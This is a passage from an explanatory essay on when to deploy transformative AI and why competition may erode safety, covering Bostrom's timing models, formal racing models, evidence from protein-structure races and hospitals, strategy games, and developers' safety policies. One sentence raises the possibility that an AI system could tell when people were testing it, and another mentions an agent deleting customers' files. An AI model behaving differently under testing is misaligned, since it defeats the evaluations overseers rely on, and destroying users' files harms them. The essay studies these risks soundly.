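| 1% | Wait 170 years, launch at 9% risk | Launch at once, at 50% risk |
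| 10% | Wait 38 years, launch at 0.9% | Wait 9.4 years, launch at 19% |
| 50% | Wait 8 years, launch at 0.1% | Wait 3.9 years, launch at 3% |
| 90% | Wait 3 years, launch at 0.04% | Wait 1.7 years, launch at 1% |

Bostrom and Binder reach different answers mainly because they count different losses. At Bostrom's death rate, about 60% of the people alive today would die during Binder's 38-year wait. Those deaths are most of the harm of waiting in Bostrom's model, but they carry no weight in Binder's. Extinction is a larger loss in Binder's model, which counts the entire human future, than in Bostrom's, which counts only the years that living people would have had.

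Bostrom finds that both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch, because fast progress completes most of the work within a year or two and slow progress reduces the risk too little each year to justify waiting. If a 50% risk falls by 1% of its value each year, waiting one year raises the chance of a safe launch from 50% to 50.5%, a relative gain of 1%. Over the same year, about 2.5% of the people who might have benefited die. Long waits make sense only between these extremes, and only if the risk starts high. Binder's model has the same pattern, but slow progress justifies an immediate launch at 50% risk only if it is about as low as the background risk, around 0.1% a year.

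Bostrom then adds other things people might care about. With a risk that starts at 50% and falls 10% a year, the wait rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years if people value each year of life 3% less than the year before. It falls to 6.7 years if life after the launch is also twice as good, and rises again to 8.4 if people are also moderately averse to gambling with their lives. If the risk instead falls 1% a year, the same changes take the wait from nothing to 29 years, back to nothing, and then to 4.4 years. His conclusion that waits should be short therefore holds across these assumptions when safety research is going well, but depends on them when it is going badly.

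People's interests also conflict in ways that an average doesn't show. An ill 80-year-old has little to gain from a safer launch in twenty years, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait for one. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier, because people who are poor or sick have less to lose and can't wait as long.

### The time until AGI and the pause after it

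These models assume the developer can launch whenever it likes. But nobody can build AGI yet, so Bostrom divides the wait into the time until AGI exists and any deliberate pause between having it and deploying it at scale. These periods match the claim's two conditions, since long timelines extend the time until AGI and the absence of a deployment race makes the pause possible.

He expects the pause to be much more productive than the same amount of time beforehand. Before AGI exists, researchers must work on weaker systems and hope that the results carry over. Once it exists, they can study the real system, test it under controlled conditions while slowly increasing its capabilities, and use it to help with the research. Progress should then slow as they solve the easier problems.

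In one of Bostrom's eight scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about 3.6 months, then at 25% for a year, then at 5% for five years, and finally at 2%. If the risk starts at 50%, it falls to about 39% in the five years before AGI. It then falls to 27% in the next 3.6 months, a slightly larger drop than in the previous five years. After another year it reaches 20%, and the developer launches, having paused for 1.3 years.

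Bostrom also lets the developer shorten the time until AGI. In the same scenario, it then skips the five years, builds AGI at once and still pauses for 1.3 years. It launches five years sooner, but at a risk of about 26% instead of 20%. If the risk starts at 80%, the developer uses all five years and then pauses for 2.2 more. Bostrom sums up his findings as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On his assumptions, the chance to pause is valuable in most scenarios, while a long timeline is often a disadvantage. He concludes that small changes in the length of the pause probably matter more than equally small changes in the time until AGI, and are easier to bring about.

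The burst of progress is plausible, but nobody has measured it. It would be smaller if the system could tell when people were testing it, or if judging the results is the hardest problem, as Bowkis and colleagues believe. Another assumption in the model is that the danger begins only at deployment, not when the developer first uses the system for safety research.

Conditions around the time of AGI could change the best length of pause. Systems just short of AGI might start a major war or make bioweapons easier to produce. If they doubled the death rate, the best pause from an 80% starting risk would fall from 2.2 to 1.3 years in the scenario above. A medical breakthrough that cut death rates to the level Bostrom expects from superintelligent AI would lengthen the pause to 7.4 years, or to 22 years for people who discount the future at 1.5% a year instead of 3%. He doesn't estimate how likely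 such a breakthrough is, but he says it could delay the best launch date considerably.

Bostrom thinks a relatively attractive way to pause is for the front-runner to use up its own lead. Such a pause needs no new regulator, ends when a rival catches up, and avoids many of the ways a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. He estimates that current leads are a few months long. In his scenarios, the fastest safety progress lasts about that long, so even a short lead could be very useful if the developer saves it for that period.

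### What safety tests add

Bostrom also considers a developer that doesn't know how dangerous its system is and thinks the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Once the developer has AGI, it runs a new test each time safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth. A system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails the test 20% of the time. The test is good at identifying very dangerous systems but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one.

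Without tests, the developer does best to fix the length of its pause in advance, but tests let it launch early after a run of passes and hold back after failures. In the scenario where AGI is five years away, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In the scenario where AGI is already available, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the average risk at launch slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. The developer is still better off because it spends less time holding back systems that are probably safe.

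The improvements are small, at most about 3.6% on Bostrom's measure of how well things go for living people. He attributes this to his assumption that tests are infrequent and insensitive, and notes that researchers could also use real tests to decide what to work on next. A test is useful only if the people in charge will act on the result. A developer with a rival two weeks behind could run the same tests, but it might have to launch a system that failed them.

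### Objections and replies

Most of the published criticism of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concerns whose interests he counts. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström finds it striking that the paper considers only people alive today, since Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. He calls the passage that postpones considering everyone else's interests a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions by presenting them as just the output of a calculation. A commenter on the paper's online version argued that any earlier generation that reasoned this way would have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago.

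Bostrom told commenters that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. He regards it as one component of a more plausible view and thinks it is worth working out what each component implies. Another commenter defended using the stance, arguing that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, nearly all of whom are already alive.

Even people who care only about the living may want more than long and pleasant lives, such as for their children to be happy, for the world not to end, or to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answers that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for parents an earlier one, so the two roughly cancel. He thinks AI could help people understand the world, and that the wish for the world not to end belongs in the analysis he has postponed. Häggström objects that the answer about children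 and parents still covers only people alive today. He also doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for a thousand years of life.

Häggström's other complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. In the comparison with surgery the patient decides, but an AI company would decide for everybody. Häggström thinks a developer should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before it launches. When a commenter raised a similar point, Bostrom replied that people can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. He added that the actual decision will probably come from a process that is neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. His reply is a fair defence of the calculation, but it means the calculation can't show that anyone is entitled to launch.

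The same commenter expected people to quote Bostrom's paper as vague support for going faster. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. He writes in the paper that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

Bostrom's formula shows how much the answer depends on ignoring future generations. If the risk of extinction at launch starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, his basic model has the developer launch after 9.4 years, when the risk is 19% and people alive today have a life expectancy of about 910 more years. If the developer waits 20 years instead, the risk falls to 6% and their life expectancy to about 813 years. Anyone who would give up about a tenth of their life expectancy to reduce the risk of extinction that much should want the developer to wait roughly twice as long.

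## Why would a deployment race reduce safety?

A developer without rivals can keep waiting until another year of safety work is no longer worth the delay. If a rival is close behind, waiting may only let the rival launch first, possibly with a less safe system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives three reasons to expect more danger from a race, which it presumes would be between the United States and China. There would be less time for alignment, money and people would move away from safety research, and the two sides would find it harder to cooperate on that research.

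Economists and political scientists have modelled how rivalry leads developers to cut back on safety. These models can be used to work out which conditions matter, but not to predict what a particular company or government will do.

### How much safety can the leader afford?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's own *s* is the probability that its AI works, and 1 − *s* is the probability that it causes a disaster.

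A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking would then be worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, because that is the chance that its own AI works. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what the leader's success is worth to the runner-up. The runner-up overtakes if

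*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* > Δ/*e*

The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/*e*, the lead divided by the enmity, without tempting the runner-up to overtake. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can take full precautions.

With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity, the leader's safety is only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Its safety rises to 0.5 at an enmity of 0.4 and to 1 at an enmity of 0.2. When enmity is 0.4, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.3 to overtake, which would give it a 30% chance of success and an expected value of 0.3. Staying behind gives it a 50% chance of an outcome worth 0.6, which has the same expected value, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

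At maximum enmity, the leader can use only its lead for safety. With less enmity, it can use more than its lead, because the runner-up would rather see a rival succeed than take a larger risk itself. Bostrom later suggested that a front-runner use up its lead on a pause. This is conservative if the rivals are on tolerable terms, because the front-runner might be able to pause for longer.

The model assumes that every precaution slows a team down. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *AI arms race*, objected that teams may need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. This is a good objection for faults that customers would notice, such as an AI agent deleting their files, but a weaker one for faults that appear only once a system is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, because until then a developer loses nothing by being careless.

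### More rivals, and more knowledge about them

Armstrong and his co-authors also model teams that know less. In one version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In another, each team knows only its own. Capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. The higher µ is, the more capability decides who wins and the less a team gains by skimping on safety. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, for three combinations.

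| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of five teams expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it has little to lose by making its own AI less safe. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, extra teams make it more likely that the top two are close in capability. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams cut corners then, and five teams are rarely all weak. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to about 1%.

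Surprisingly, the model's race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows a rival is right behind it has to give up nearly all its precautions, while a team that knows nothing sets its precautions for an average race. When enmity is low and cutting corners greatly helps a team win, the paper's formulas show that full knowledge is safer than having each team know only its own capability (last row of the table). This is an exception to the abstract's claim that the danger grows as teams learn more.

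Later work makes openness look better. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that are racing to use a dangerous military technology and face a tradeoff between safety and performance. When these states learn about their rivals, those that find they are far apart compete less, while those that find they are close cut safety drastically. The first effect is usually stronger, so public knowledge is less risky than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive, meaning that a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a state that overestimates its rival puts too much into capability. On this evidence, whether developers should publish more about their progress depends on how much a narrow win is worth. Openness could be dangerous if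 the first company to build a transformative system would gain lasting control over the others, but it is more likely to help if customers could switch to a competitor six months later.

### When the laggard is the danger

In Armstrong's model, a bigger lead never reduces safety, because the runner-up either overtakes the leader or does not deploy. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which the laggard can deploy while still behind. Two states start with different levels of knowledge about a technology, and each has some chance of learning more in each period. Each state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version gives a state its best chance of winning, but it also carries the greatest risk of a disaster, which would hurt both sides. A state that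 reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely.

If enmity is moderate or the laggard is very weak, the laggard holds back, and the race becomes more dangerous when the laggard catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology has a decent chance of working, the laggard deploys something it barely understands, because that may be its best chance of winning. The leader may then hurry too, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. In this case, the danger falls when the laggard catches up, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

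Which of these happens depends mainly on enmity multiplied by the chance that the laggard's less advanced technology works. A seven-month American lead over China would be reassuring if Chinese developers thought they had no chance from that distance, or didn't much mind losing, but much less so if the Chinese government thought that losing would be a disaster and that a rushed system might still win. Stafford and his co-authors assume that the two states settle on the least dangerous stable outcome, so real races could be worse.

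*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for the idea that developers who fall behind in a race act less safely. The support is limited because the finding came from exploratory analysis, the race was short, and the experiment covered only risks to the player who took them.

### Why don't they all slow down?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), drawing on work about cooperation by Amanda Askell and colleagues, describes companies facing a collective action problem. One company cuts its safety testing to release sooner, and the others do the same to keep up. They end up in roughly the same relative positions, with less safety than any of them would like. If this is right, every company could prefer a slower race and still have no reason to slow down alone.

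Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how strong this pressure might be. In Gan's model, three laboratories are moving from the Automated Coder to a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, milestones that the AI Futures Project uses. Each chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, figures that Gan takes from an example by the AI Futures Project. If the laboratories followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the transition would take 69 months and the risk would be about 6%.

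To explain the difference, Gan asks how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a laboratory accepts it. He measures danger as accumulated hazard, which for small amounts is close to the probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the month must remove 0.25% of hazard to compensate the laboratories for being paid later. For a racing laboratory, it must remove 8.3%. About 0.5 percentage points of this arise because each of the three laboratories counts only a third of the danger it adds, and another 7.5 come from competition for a commercial prize. In the model, a laboratory that arrives a year before two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if they all arrive together.

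If only one laboratory adopts the slow pace, its rivals reduce the share of their computing power used for capability research only from 50% to 35%. The risk then falls to 57%, so one laboratory acting alone achieves roughly a quarter of the reduction that a rule for all three would.

Gan assumes that the laboratories race at full speed and then calculates how strong the competition must be to explain it, so the model can't show that real laboratories are under this much pressure. The 75% risk at full speed is also a judgement. If the risk is 25% instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4%, and competition for the prize explains less of the difference. Gan's laboratories race to build systems, so this is a capabilities race in the terms used here, but the same pressures would apply to a laboratory deciding whether to spend another month on testing.

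Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing an industry among more companies can lead them to move resources from safety to speed, even if the industry's total resources stay the same. If the market is large enough, the companies race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off on average.

In other models, self-interest can lead competitors to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, have two companies choose how fast to develop at every moment, while safety research advances at a steady speed. Once the best system gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is high, both racing at full speed for ever is no longer stable, because a leader would do better to slow down. The companies can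 then keep to the pace of safety research without any government telling them to. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and restraint are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. Both would be better off with restraint, but a company that slows down while its rival keeps racing just loses its lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a related argument that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

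Fudenberg and Koh find that this kind of restraint often breaks down if companies can hide what they have built until they release it, because one company can then gain a long lead before its rival reacts. This is a stronger argument for openness than anything in Armstrong's model, where teams choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to one another.

Competition can even make companies deploy too late. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that a company may hold back to learn from a rival's experience with a new system. They expect premature deployment when moving first brings an advantage, and think it becomes more likely as companies' technologies become more similar.

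### Does safety research help more or less in a race?

Even if a race reduces safety, an extra piece of safety research could be worth either more or less during a race than without one. A race leaves more risk for the research to remove, but developers may not adopt the results, or may use them as an excuse to go faster.

Whether developers adopt precautions depends on the alignment tax, the speed they give up for safety. In Armstrong's model, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. If research halved this reduction, the runner-up would have to give up twice as much safety to overtake the leader, and the leader could maintain a safety level of 2Δ/*e*. A developer in a hurry would adopt the precautions that slowed it less, even if its motives stayed the same.

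Other research might make carelessness less dangerous. Suppose a new technique has no drawbacks and halves the chance of disaster at every level of precaution. The table shows the effects of both kinds of research when all capabilities are public. The paper doesn't include these calculations, but they follow from its assumptions.

| Lead | Enmity | Chance of disaster without new research | If precautions cost half as much speed | If a free technique halves the danger at every level of precaution |
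|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 99% | 98% | About 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 50% | 0% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

Making precautions less burdensome helps most in a moderate race. In a desperate race, the leader can take hardly any precautions even after halving the burden, and in a mild race it already takes all of them. The free technique halves the risk in the most desperate race, where developers have almost no precautions left to cut, but raises it from zero to 40% in the mildest race.

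That surprising last result occurs because the technique makes overtaking less dangerous. Without it, the runner-up can overtake only by adding 20 percentage points to the chance of disaster, which isn't worth it at low enmity. The technique reduces this to 10 points, and overtaking becomes attractive. The leader cuts its precautions to stay in front, and the two keep undercutting each other until the runner-up has none left and the leader has only 0.2. The risk would then be 80% without the technique, which halves it to 40%.

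This is an extreme form of risk compensation, in which people respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk. The teams in the model know their exact positions in the race and react at once, so real developers would probably lose less of the safety gain. Stafford and his co-authors find a similar pattern in their more detailed model. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, the states' choices depend on the chance that each use of the most powerful available version causes a disaster. Above about 20%, neither state uses that version until it is safe. Between 17% and 20%, they use it only if the laggard catches up, and below 17% they use it whenever they can. Research that reduces the risk from just above 17% to just below it therefore makes a disaster more likely overall.

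When the states are more hostile to each other, they use the dangerous version even when it is riskier, so making it safer is more likely to reduce the total risk. Safety research may therefore be least likely to backfire in a bitter race, because developers are already taking the risks it might otherwise encourage. This counts against the view that safety work needs calm conditions to be useful, although the worst time to release a partial safety improvement may be during a rivalry in which both sides are still avoiding the dangerous version.

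### What would have happened anyway?

Binder's model of a developer without rivals leads to a similar worry about publishing safety techniques. In the example where safety work reduces the launch risk by 10% a year, humanity should wait until that risk falls to about 1%. A government that fears nuclear attack might put the yearly danger to itself at 1% instead of 0.1%, and so launch at about 9%. If someone then publishes a technique that cuts the risk from 12% to 8%, the government launches at once, although humanity would be better off waiting.

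Although the launch is bad, the technique didn't necessarily do harm. Without it, ordinary safety work would have reduced the risk from 12% to 9% in a little under three years, and the government would then have launched anyway, at a slightly higher risk than with the technique. The technique makes things worse only if somebody would have used those three years to prevent the launch, for example by negotiating an agreement that made the government feel less threatened.

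Stafford's main model assumes that a state that keeps waiting may learn to deploy without any risk, which makes early deployment more wasteful. When Stafford and his co-authors drop this assumption, making the technology safer can still raise the total risk. This suggests that researchers should ask why an impatient developer is waiting. If it will launch eventually anyway, a better safety technique is probably a benefit. If it is holding back because the system is visibly too dangerous, and others are using the delay to reach an agreement, publishing a partial solution could be a mistake.

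### How much of the gain do developers give back?

Gan's model gives a rough estimate of the overall effect. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and the three laboratories don't change their speed, the risk falls from 75% to 63%. But the laboratories respond by raising the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Their response cancels about a quarter of the reduction in risk, and up to about a third when safety research improves more.

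Under the common rule, where development is slower and the risk is already far lower, the same improvement reduces the risk from 5.8% to 4.9%, or by less than one percentage point. In the race, it reduces the risk by about nine points, even after the laboratories use part of the benefit to move faster.

The common rule removes 69 points, far more than the improvement in research does. But slowing down may not be the better use of money, because nobody knows whether a binding rule for all developers would cost more or less than making safety research a quarter more productive.

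Fudenberg and Koh find that better safety research can also help end the race. Suppose a company's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and the hazard is a constant 0.3 whenever the best system is ahead of safety. Lasting restraint is then impossible if safety research moves at half the top speed of development. At nine-tenths of that speed, restraint is stable and permanent full-speed racing isn't, because a company that keeps pace with safety gives up very little growth. The companies still develop faster than they would with slower safety research, but this adds no danger as long as they don't get ahead of safety. However, if the danger rises steadily with the distance ahead of safety, racing can remain stable even when safety research is almost as fast as development.

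Better safety research therefore makes laboratories hurry in Gan's model, but can make companies hold back in Fudenberg and Koh's. One reason is that Gan's laboratories each pick a single pace for the whole period, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies can adjust to what their rival does. Real developers can also adjust, but only to the rival actions they can see.

All three of these recent models also treat some aspect of safety research as fixed, although a race might change it. Fudenberg and Koh fix the speed of safety research, Gan fixes its share of computing power at 5%, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of a race to AGI, fixes the rate at which the players learn to make AGI safe. If racing companies moved their safety researchers to other work, the field would make less progress, and a researcher funded from outside might add more than these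 models imply. That extra contribution would shrink if the same companies stopped giving outsiders access to their systems, or if rival countries refused to use one another's techniques.

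## What does the evidence say about competition and safety?

In most racing models, a developer with a close rival gives up some safety for speed. This is hard to test on AI companies because there are only a few leading ones, they keep much of their safety work private, and all of them have rivals. Economists have found better data in biology, where scientists leave a public record of how long they worked on a project and how well they did it.

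### Scientists who fear a rival

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied researchers who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a shape gets more of the credit, so a team that suspects it has a rival may stop before its work is as good as it could be. Because proteins that matter for medicine attract more teams than obscure ones, Hill and Stein predicted that scientists would rush the most important projects and do them worst.

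Hill and Stein's data come from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Most journals require scientists to deposit a structure there before publication. Scientists usually solve a structure by growing a crystal of the protein, firing X-rays at it and building a model that fits the resulting pattern. Better crystals and more patient modelling take time. Hill and Stein started with 128,876 structures and narrowed them to 20,434, mainly by keeping only papers that reported a single structure and only the first solution of each protein.

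The archive holds objective measures of how well each scientist did the work, regardless of how important the protein is. Hill and Stein combined three of them into one index: how fine the detail is, how well the model fits data that the scientist held back, and how many of the model's angles are physically unrealistic. They also predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only facts known before anyone solved it, such as the species and the number of earlier papers on the protein.

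They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of this ranking with proteins at the 10th. The more promising proteins were about 60% more likely to end up in a race between two teams (roughly 10% instead of 6%). Laboratories finished their structures about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average structure down to about the bottom quarter.

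Differences in difficulty probably explain only a small part of the quality gap between promising proteins and others. When Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, which is a good predictor of difficulty, the gap shrank by only a tenth. They also found that senior scientists did worse work on their promising proteins than on their other ones, so the gap doesn't come only from careless people choosing promising proteins.

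Their best test uses structural-genomics groups, which receive public money to solve the structures of a wide variety of proteins. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of them and have less to gain from being first. If difficulty explained the gap, quality should fall just as steeply for these groups as for ordinary laboratories. It fell less steeply, and the difference between the two slopes estimates the effect of competition. The table compares this estimate with the others.

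| Comparison | Difference in time | Difference in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Promising and unpromising proteins, ordinary laboratories | 2.5 months sooner | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, relative to structural-genomics groups | Over 4 months sooner | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Human and other proteins, using the extra competition for human ones | About 2 months sooner | 0.2 standard deviations lower |
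| Structures that were in a recorded race and structures that weren't | About 5 months sooner | No clear difference |
| Survey of structural biologists: rival very likely or very unlikely | 6 months sooner | 3.4% lower on an index of planned checks |

The fourth comparison is the most direct, and it doesn't fit the theory. Laboratories in a recorded race worked faster, but their structures were no worse. Hill and Stein point out that scientists respond to the threat of a rival, which a record of actual races measures poorly. Such noise makes any real effect look smaller, but it should shrink the differences in time and quality by the same proportion, and the difference in time is still large. Another possible explanation is that two teams are more likely to solve an easy protein at the same time, and easy proteins get good scores. Hill and Stein's third comparison tries to avoid both problems,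 but it works only if human proteins differ in quality from others solely because more teams want them.

The survey avoids some of these difficulties because Hill and Stein decided at random what each scientist was told. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Those told that another team was almost certainly working on it expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that nobody else was working on it. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments. Answers from more than 8,000 researchers across several sciences were broadly similar. Competition reduced the expected time by a third but the planned checks by only a few per cent, so scientists in a hurry may keep most of their checks and save time elsewhere. They may also do the same checks less thoroughly, which the survey didn't measure, and respondents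 may claim to be more careful than they are.

The loss of quality mattered for drug design, because about 35% of the ordinary laboratories' structures were too coarse to meet a proposed standard for it. Other teams later solved many of the proteins again and closed about three-quarters of the gap that Hill and Stein attribute to competition. They usually had to start with a new crystal. Hill and Stein estimate that this extra work has cost a total of $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971.

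A bad enough mistake in AI might be impossible to repair, so an equal loss of care could do far more harm than in biology. The prospect of disaster also gives developers a reason for caution that biologists lack. A biologist who publishes a poor structure first still gets most of the credit, while a company that causes a catastrophe would suffer along with everyone else. The study is good evidence that fear of a rival makes capable people hurry, and fairly good evidence that hurrying makes their work worse. It can't show how much care a developer would give up when its own survival is at stake.

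### When competition improves quality

Competition between English hospitals has had opposite effects on death rates at different times. A reform in the 1990s let hospitals compete on price as well as quality. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that hospitals with more rivals cut their waiting times but had higher death rates from heart attacks. Buyers could see the waiting times but had little information about the death rates. From 2006, patients could choose their hospital, while the government fixed the price of each treatment. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) found that patients in areas with more competition became less likely to die, and that their treatment cost no more.

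The comparison suggests that competition improves the aspects of quality that buyers can see but may worsen the others, particularly when sellers also compete on price. AI customers notice everyday faults but not dangers that appear only in much more capable systems, so competition could make current products safer while reducing developers' work on catastrophic risks.

### What strategy games have found

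Because a race to transformative AI can't be run as an experiment, researchers have simulated one in a game. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually play two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two political actions and decides how to divide its AI research, and it can keep either choice secret. Research unlocks new capabilities, ending with what the designers call radically transformative AI. When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll usually helps determine whether it is safe.

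Players in charge of companies told governments how important safety was and then tended to neglect it. Some put it off until the last stage of the game, and others tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every session the facilitator offered the deploying team the option to delay over safety concerns, and no team took it, even though many players already knew about the risks of AI. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or develop the final system together, somebody often broke the agreement.

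The result is weak evidence about real companies. The game's victory conditions reward teams for getting ahead, and its designers deliberately made companies outpace governments that don't act early. Teams often reached the final technology on the last turn, too late for a cautious player to benefit from waiting. Losing also has no consequences for the players outside the game.

All the observations also came from three facilitators, who had helped design the game and wrote the paper with one colleague. They had filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the rest depends on memory. Most sessions included people who worked on AI or were training to, and five took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. No comparison group played the same game without a race, so nobody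 knows whether players would have delayed without one.

The games are more useful for finding ways a plan could fail. For example, some players signed treaties to slow down and secretly carried on, so a proposal for such a treaty needs to explain how it would deal with this. The only direct evidence of how often such behaviour occurs in the real world is what developers have written and done.

### What developers promise

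The clearest support for the theory comes from the companies' own safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't add meaningfully to the overall risk.

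This clause shows that OpenAI expected pressure from careless rivals, but not that it gave in to that pressure. A conditional promise can even help restrain a race, since a rival has less to gain from neglecting safety if it knows others will respond. The danger is that each company uses the least careful competitor as an excuse, and safety standards across the industry fall to that competitor's level.

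Anthropic went further in February 2026, when a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the pledge to pause training. The original policy, from 2023, set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level required. It required Anthropic, in wording quoted by PC Gamer, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the new version the most significant update so far.

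Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer seemed sensible "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the front-runner's reasoning in Armstrong's model, where the front-runner can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a separate appendix of commitments related to competitors, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, kept it.

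Anthropic built its reputation on caution, so its decision to drop a central promise and name its rivals as the reason is evidence that rivalry matters. But there are at least two other possible reasons. One is that the old promise was hard to apply, since a promise to stop at a threshold is of limited use if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. When it introduced the new version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that more than two years of experience had taught it a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. According to Zvi's summary in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the problems the company reported included great uncertainty about how much risk its models posed, especially in biology.

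The other explanation is self-interest. Pausing is expensive for any company, and it looks better to blame rivals than to admit that a promise has become inconvenient. Zvi thinks Anthropic had already changed its requirements somewhat when they were inconvenient, before it gave up hard commitments. Even without close rivals, a company with large bills and impatient investors might have wanted more freedom. Outsiders can't separate these motives, but Kaplan's statement makes it likely that competition was one of them.

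The same policy also gives some evidence that safety practices can spread between rivals. Anthropic says, and Zvi accepts, that its 2023 policy prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own safety frameworks. California and New York later put the idea into law with SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Political pressure may also have influenced the companies, and publishing a framework disrupts a company far less than stopping a training run. Competitors plausibly copy precautions that are easy to adopt and good for their reputation, but resist those that would delay them by months.

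### What developers did in 2026

Several developers stopped for safety in 2026, during what was probably the most intense competition the industry had seen. This contradicts the simplest version of the theory, which predicts that competing developers won't stop for safety at all.

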